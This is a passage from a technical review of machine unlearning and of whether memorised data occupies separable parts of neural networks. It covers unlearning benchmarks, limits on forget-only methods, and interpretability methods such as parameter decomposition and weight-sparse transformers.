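where η is the step size. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error on the kept example is approximately proportional to (x_q · x_f)². If all the feature vectors have length 1, an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one suffers nine times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.3.

Dolgova and Stich then deleted half the couches from the training data of a CIFAR-100 classifier. The table gives the accuracy of several unlearning methods. On the deleted couches, a method should match the retrained network's accuracy of 47.4% rather than fall to zero.

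| Method | All new images | Deleted couches | Remaining training couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72.1% | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% |
| Random labels | 67.9% | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% |
| SalUn | 67.9% | 67.2% | 81.2% | 43.0% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 70.8% | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% |

After gradient ascent, the network's accuracy was only 2.5 points below the retrained network's on all new images, but 33.1 points below it on the remaining training couches. The network had also forgotten too little, since it still recognised 68.6% of the deleted couches.

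SalUn trains only selected weights on random labels, so comparing it with training the whole network on random labels gives some idea of what the selection achieves. SalUn made the network forget slightly more of the deleted couches but did more damage to the remaining ones. The extra damage may be partly chance, because results for the remaining couches varied by several points between runs. Still, there is no sign that restricting the changes protected similar images.

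Dolgova and Stich attribute the damage to the answers these methods train the network to give for the deleted images. A network retrained without some couches would not label them at random. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, trains a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and uses its predictions as the new answers. Its results on both the deleted and the remaining couches were much closer to those of a retrained network, even though it did not restrict which weights could change. When the small network was trained on random retained images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the 47.4% it should have matched.

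Further training on the retain set repairs only part of the damage. Dolgova and Stich prove, for a simplified model, that this training can restore correct predictions on the retained examples but not on new examples that resemble the deleted ones. This may be why their method nearly matched retraining on the remaining couches but fell 6.6 points short of it on new ones.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by extending DEL. They scored each weight separately on the forget set and the retain set, then ranked weights by either the difference between the two scores or their ratio. If one weight scores 0.9 on the forget set and 0.8 on the retain set, and another scores 0.5 and 0.1, DEL ranks the first higher. Ranking by difference puts the second first, because its difference is 0.4 and the other's is 0.1. They measured the damage on the 4,575 retained images that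 most closely matched the forgotten ones, and report less of it across eleven settings. However, no scoring rule can help if similar images depend on the same weights.

### What the forget set cannot tell an unlearning method

DEL and Local Teacher Distillation both need the retain set, which a developer may no longer have. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. They prove that for some learning algorithms, no such method can reliably match retraining.

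An algorithm can learn a threshold by returning the smallest number labelled positive. If one training set has positive examples at 3, 4 and 90, and another has them at 3, 60 and 90, both produce a threshold of 3. Retraining without the example at 3 would give 4 for the first set and 60 for the second. An unlearning method given only the model and the removal request has the same input in both cases, so it cannot give the right answer to both.

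Localisation does not help here. The model has only one number, so we know which one to change, but we cannot work out its new value from the old one alone. For a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the gap between the two retrained models can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed ε holds for every training set, even when only one example is removed.

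The model would have to store the missing information, and Radić and colleagues calculate how much it needs to support later removals. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples at positions chosen from 1,024,000. For one family of such training sets, the ordinary threshold contains log₂(1,024,000/1,000) = 10 bits of information about the data. To support exact removal of any 100 examples, the model would have to store at least 100 times as much, or 1,000 bits.

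These limits apply to methods that must work for every training set and every request. They don't rule out success in particular cases, and Radić and colleagues have not calculated them for modern neural networks. A large network that memorises much of its retain set might already contain the information needed to remove other data. It is an open question whether an unlearning method could use that information.

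### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in what they do to the selected weights. DEL resets them, which erases whatever they stored but leaves any memory outside the selection intact unless later training disturbs it. The methods that Lee and colleagues tested train the selected weights gradually, so these weights can counteract data stored elsewhere. Resetting should therefore depend more than gradual training on finding the right location. Running DEL on Lee and colleagues' models, where the location is known, would test this.

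The studies also differ in both model type and data type, so the disagreement can't be attributed to either alone. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues removed particular images from classifiers, which could still recognise many of them from similar images. Guo and colleagues changed facts that a language model had probably learned from many documents and judged success by whether it gave the new answer. Lee and colleagues' invented authors are a special case because the facts about them appear nowhere else, so removing the training examples is nearly the same as removing the knowledge.

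Whether a study tests outputs or relearning may matter most. Lee and colleagues measured what the model could produce and found that targeting the wrong location worked as well as targeting the right one. Guo and colleagues found their clearest differences when they changed the type of question or retrained the model. Both results would make sense if editing almost any location can hide an answer but editing only some can remove the underlying information. The recovery of memorised pictures from pruned image generators also shows that an answer can disappear while the information remains.

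Evidence that targeting the right weights makes unlearning last is still mixed. When Boglioni and colleagues specified which weights held the data, the unlearning method they tested was the most resistant to their recovery attack for e-mail addresses but had no clear advantage for phone numbers. Selective gradient masking gives stronger results, but it reserves the weights during training, so it does not have to find them afterwards.

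A more direct test would apply Guo and colleagues' relearning procedure to the models that Lee and colleagues unlearned in the right and wrong places. Both groups would start with similar outputs, so a difference in how quickly they relearned the other half of the forget set would have to come from what remained in their weights. A model that had never seen the forget set should go through the same training for comparison. If only the models unlearned in the wrong place relearned faster than this model, location would matter for lasting removal even though it didn't affect the original scores.

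## What localised memorisation would let researchers explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, the steps by which it computes its outputs. Unlike a general rule, a list of phone numbers has no such steps to find, and no description of it is much shorter than the list itself. If memorised data occupied its own part of a network, researchers could describe that part as a lookup table, which pairs each input with an output, and look for steps only in the rest.

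### Looking for steps in a lookup

In the post series *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to read such a table. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. An athlete's sport is a fact rather than a passage from one document, but the model still has to memorise it because the athlete's name gives little clue to it.

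The researchers first narrowed the problem to five MLP layers. Attention in the earliest layers combines an athlete's first name and surname, and the five MLP layers turn the pair into activations from which a simple classifier can identify the sport. These layers were enough to get the sport right for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

The layers cannot just add up evidence from the two names. Suppose a neuron gives each name a score and switches on when the total is above 1. If it switches on for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the four scores add up to more than 2, so it must also switch on for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The network therefore has to respond to the combination, which a single neuron can do by computing

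ReLU(m + j − 1)

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone else.

If many neurons each recognised names in this way, researchers could read the table one neuron at a time. The Google DeepMind team tested three predictions of this idea, and all of them failed:

- The five layers should work independently. But when the researchers replaced what one layer passed to another with its average value, performance fell significantly.
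- The same neurons should matter for everything the model knows about a person. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the effects of removing each neuron were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts that were both years.
- The neurons that feed the answer should combine the names themselves. In the median neuron, its own activation function accounted for only about 23% of the extra response to the full name, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

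The team also considered whether the first few layers scramble each name into a pattern unlike any other, which later layers then match to a sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, they would contain no information about the sport, but a classifier's accuracy at predicting the sport for new names rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers did largely break up the additive structure of the names, so a weaker version of the idea may be right, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

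One neuron that seemed interpretable was more active for baseball players, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping".

In the fourth post, the Google DeepMind team argues that pure memorisation should involve no meaningful steps between the names and the sports, because knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help predict George Brett's, so training has no shared structure to exploit. If the three sports were equally common and names gave no clue, recording all 1,500 would take 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits, and no rule could shorten the list. The team recommends treating these early layers as a closed box and studying the activations they produce and how later layers use them.

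The team's failure to find steps does not prove there are none. The five layers have about 50,000 neurons, and 1,500 facts are too few to determine what they all do. A model might also store some facts through others, as people do with mnemonics, and such a table would have some steps. However, the team had no more success with small networks trained to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, where they could generate as much data as they liked. After six or seven person-months, they had largely given up on finding the mechanism but did not rule out that someone else could.

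The lookup was also not confined to particular neurons or one layer. The researchers could treat it as a closed box because they knew its inputs and outputs, not because it was small.

Recall may need several explanations even without counting the lookup. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how models answer prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and describes several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the right answer. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead constructs MLP layers that hold chosen facts. Such a layer shows one way to store a table, but a trained model may do it differently.

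### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition looks for a network's parts among directions in weight space, not among its neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The mechanism may involve neurons in several layers, but it is a single direction in weight space. Removing it should change the output on inputs that require the fact and make no difference on others.

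Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains a set of components P₁ to P_C, each as large as the whole network, to have three properties:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. As few as possible are needed for any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, adds up only those, and trains the result to give the same output as the full network.
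3. Each component is simple, meaning that its matrices consist of few outer products and it spans few layers.

To encourage the third property, the method penalises the sum of |λ|^p over a component's outer products, where λ is the size of each outer product and p is between 0 and 1. If p is 0.5, one outer product of size 4 has a penalty of 2, while four of size 1 have a total penalty of 4, so the method favours the single one.

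Braun and colleagues tested APD on three networks whose mechanisms they already knew, so they could check its results. One stored features in superposition, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over more than one layer. APD recovered the known mechanisms in all three with small errors. However, the networks were tiny, and each APD component has as many parameters as the whole network. For a model with 67 million parameters, 1,000 components would contain 67 billion numbers.

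A successor from 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), made the components much smaller. Each is a single outer product in one weight matrix, and a second network learns to predict which ones each input needs. SPD checks the predictions by removing random combinations of the others, wholly or partly. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went further with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also searches for the most damaging combinations. It replaces each weight matrix with

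W′ = Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

Here u_c v_cᵀ is a component and g_c is its predicted importance for the current input. A component with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The output should hardly change, no matter which strengths the search picks. The method treats any difference between the components' sum and the original matrix as an extra component that should never be needed.

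This test prevents the method from splitting a general rule into what look like separate memories. Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, which doubles its input, and its training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. A false decomposition could give each input its own component of 2 and add a fourth component of −4 to keep the total at 2. Each input would then need only its own component to produce the right output, so the network would look like a lookup table with three entries. But restoring a second component of 2 for the input 1 changes the output from 2 to 4, which exposes the mistake. A real memory can pass the test. In the earlier example of two orthogonal keys, restoring the outer product that stores the first pair doesn't change the output for the second key.

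Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the word embeddings, so VPD covered about 28 million of these. It found about 10,000 components in use, and each token needed 205 of them on average. When the model ran with only the needed components, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. They also traced how components work together to close brackets and choose pronouns, and edited one component by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted.

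The decomposition did not fully pass its own test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, but after 320 steps it was 40.2. Supposedly unneeded components could therefore still severely disrupt the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because the search can exploit slight interference that would rarely matter in practice, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

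VPD may also miss memories of rare text. Bushnaq and colleagues count a component as in use if its average importance is above one in a million. Suppose a component is needed only for the 50 tokens of one passage, which appears once in a billion tokens. Its average importance would be at most 50 in a billion, one twentieth of the cut-off, and training would rarely favour learning it. The memory of the passage would probably end up in the unexplained difference between the components and the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to chosen subsets of data, and applying it to a set of memorised passages might avoid this problem.

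### Decomposing larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended parameter decomposition to larger models with a method called ASPD. ASPD links each component to a feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activations, and uses the component only when that feature is present. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, rather than the model's final output.

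The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models. To test whether the components were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activated one component and one text that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature, compared with removing random components.

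| Model | Odd one out found, ASPD | Odd one out found, VPD | Precision of removal relative to random, ASPD | Precision of removal relative to random, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 | 0.9 |

Guessing would find the odd one out 20% of the time, so VPD did little or no better than chance on the two larger models. However, Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves as a comparison for their own method, and decomposed one matrix at a time.

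ASPD does not require its components to add up to the original weights or to be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that these requirements had mixed or harmful effects. The requirements helped make the earlier methods convincing because they rule out the false lookup table. ASPD had too few components to give every training example its own, with 36,864 for 2 billion tokens in Qwen-3-8B, but without the requirements its components are weaker evidence of how the original weights work.

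Qwen-3-8B is the largest model researchers have applied these methods to, and they decomposed only one of its matrices. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They found components for copying and for detecting repeated names, but one of these responded to any token after a name, whereas the researchers had hoped for a signal specific to the token after "John". Isolating one memorised passage would require much finer distinctions.

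### Training networks that are easier to divide

Researchers can also train a network to have clearer parts, rather than dividing a finished one. Besides choosing clustered starting weights, Filan and colleagues added a loss term that favours clusterable weights, which also increased clustering in fully connected networks with little drop in accuracy. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It penalises connections by length, as if the neurons had positions in space, then looks for modules and their functions.

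Neither penalty distinguishes memorised data from general computation, so a cluster could contain both. Memorisation sinks are closer to what interpretability researchers need, because they could delete the sink neurons before studying the rest of the network.

OpenAI researchers divided networks more finely by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they compared sparse language models with ordinary (dense) ones that had a similar loss. They looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks, and the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing the small share of units in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were both sufficient and necessary.

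*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models. But it says sparse models keep only some language ability. Comparing models with a similar loss hides this drawback, because a sparse model presumably has to be larger or train for longer to match a dense one. The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps between them, so that the sparse models might help explain the dense one.

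Even in a sparse network, the circuit for a memorised passage might not be readable. By the earlier estimate for dense models, a random 64-token sequence would take up about 196 weights. Researchers might be able to find all 196 and remove them cleanly, yet be unable to explain why each has its particular value, except that together they reproduce the text.

### Are the stored patterns knowledge?

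Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that researchers have misread what they find in MLP layers. They applied Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar. When BERT had to choose between words such as "this" and "these" before a noun, the method picked out one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely, although the search had not used them.

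A small set of neurons can therefore support a general pattern, and finding that an output depends on a few neurons doesn't show that they hold an entry in a lookup table. The grammatical label was also only approximate, because switching off the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely too. That word appears more often with plurals but can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons partly reflect which words tend to occur together. Switching the neurons off changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices, so the rest of the model largely determined the answer.

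Edits with ROME also depended on particular wording. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge, and that researchers need to study the whole circuit, including attention. They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing has limits, but they expect a fuller understanding of the mechanism to help people control models.

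This criticism weakens claims about facts more than claims about verbatim memorisation. Someone who knows that dentists treat toothaches also knows that they treat tooth pain, but the memory of a passage can depend on its exact wording. The point about the rest of the model applies to both kinds of claim. Huang and colleagues found that reciting a passage relies heavily on ordinary language processing, so a lookup table could describe only part of how a model recites it.

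### Is a removable part also an explanation?

Removing a part of a network shows which outputs depend on it. To explain the part, a researcher has to describe what it does well enough to predict its output on untested inputs. Researchers can sometimes do one without the other. They were able to remove the value neurons that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion, but it would be wrong to describe those neurons as a table of pictures. In Pythia, a lookup table is a reasonable description of how five layers handle athletes' names, even though nobody found a separate set of neurons to remove.

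Researchers do not always need to understand how a removable part of a network works to treat it as a unit. They already treat a language model's word embeddings as a table and study what later layers do with them. Similarly, if deleting a part that stores memorised data leaves the network's other abilities unchanged, an explanation of those abilities can omit that part. The remaining network would then be easier to study, even if the deleted part stayed unexplained.

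Researchers who treat the removed part as a lookup table may overlook a procedure they would want to explain. Goodfire describes low-curvature directions as holding both memorised content and other rarely used patterns. Removing them harmed the model's arithmetic, and the model may have been calculating its sums rather than looking them up. Researchers could check by testing the model, with and without those directions, on sums that never appeared in its training data. A lookup table would have no entries for those sums, so if the directions still helped, they would have to contain more than a table.
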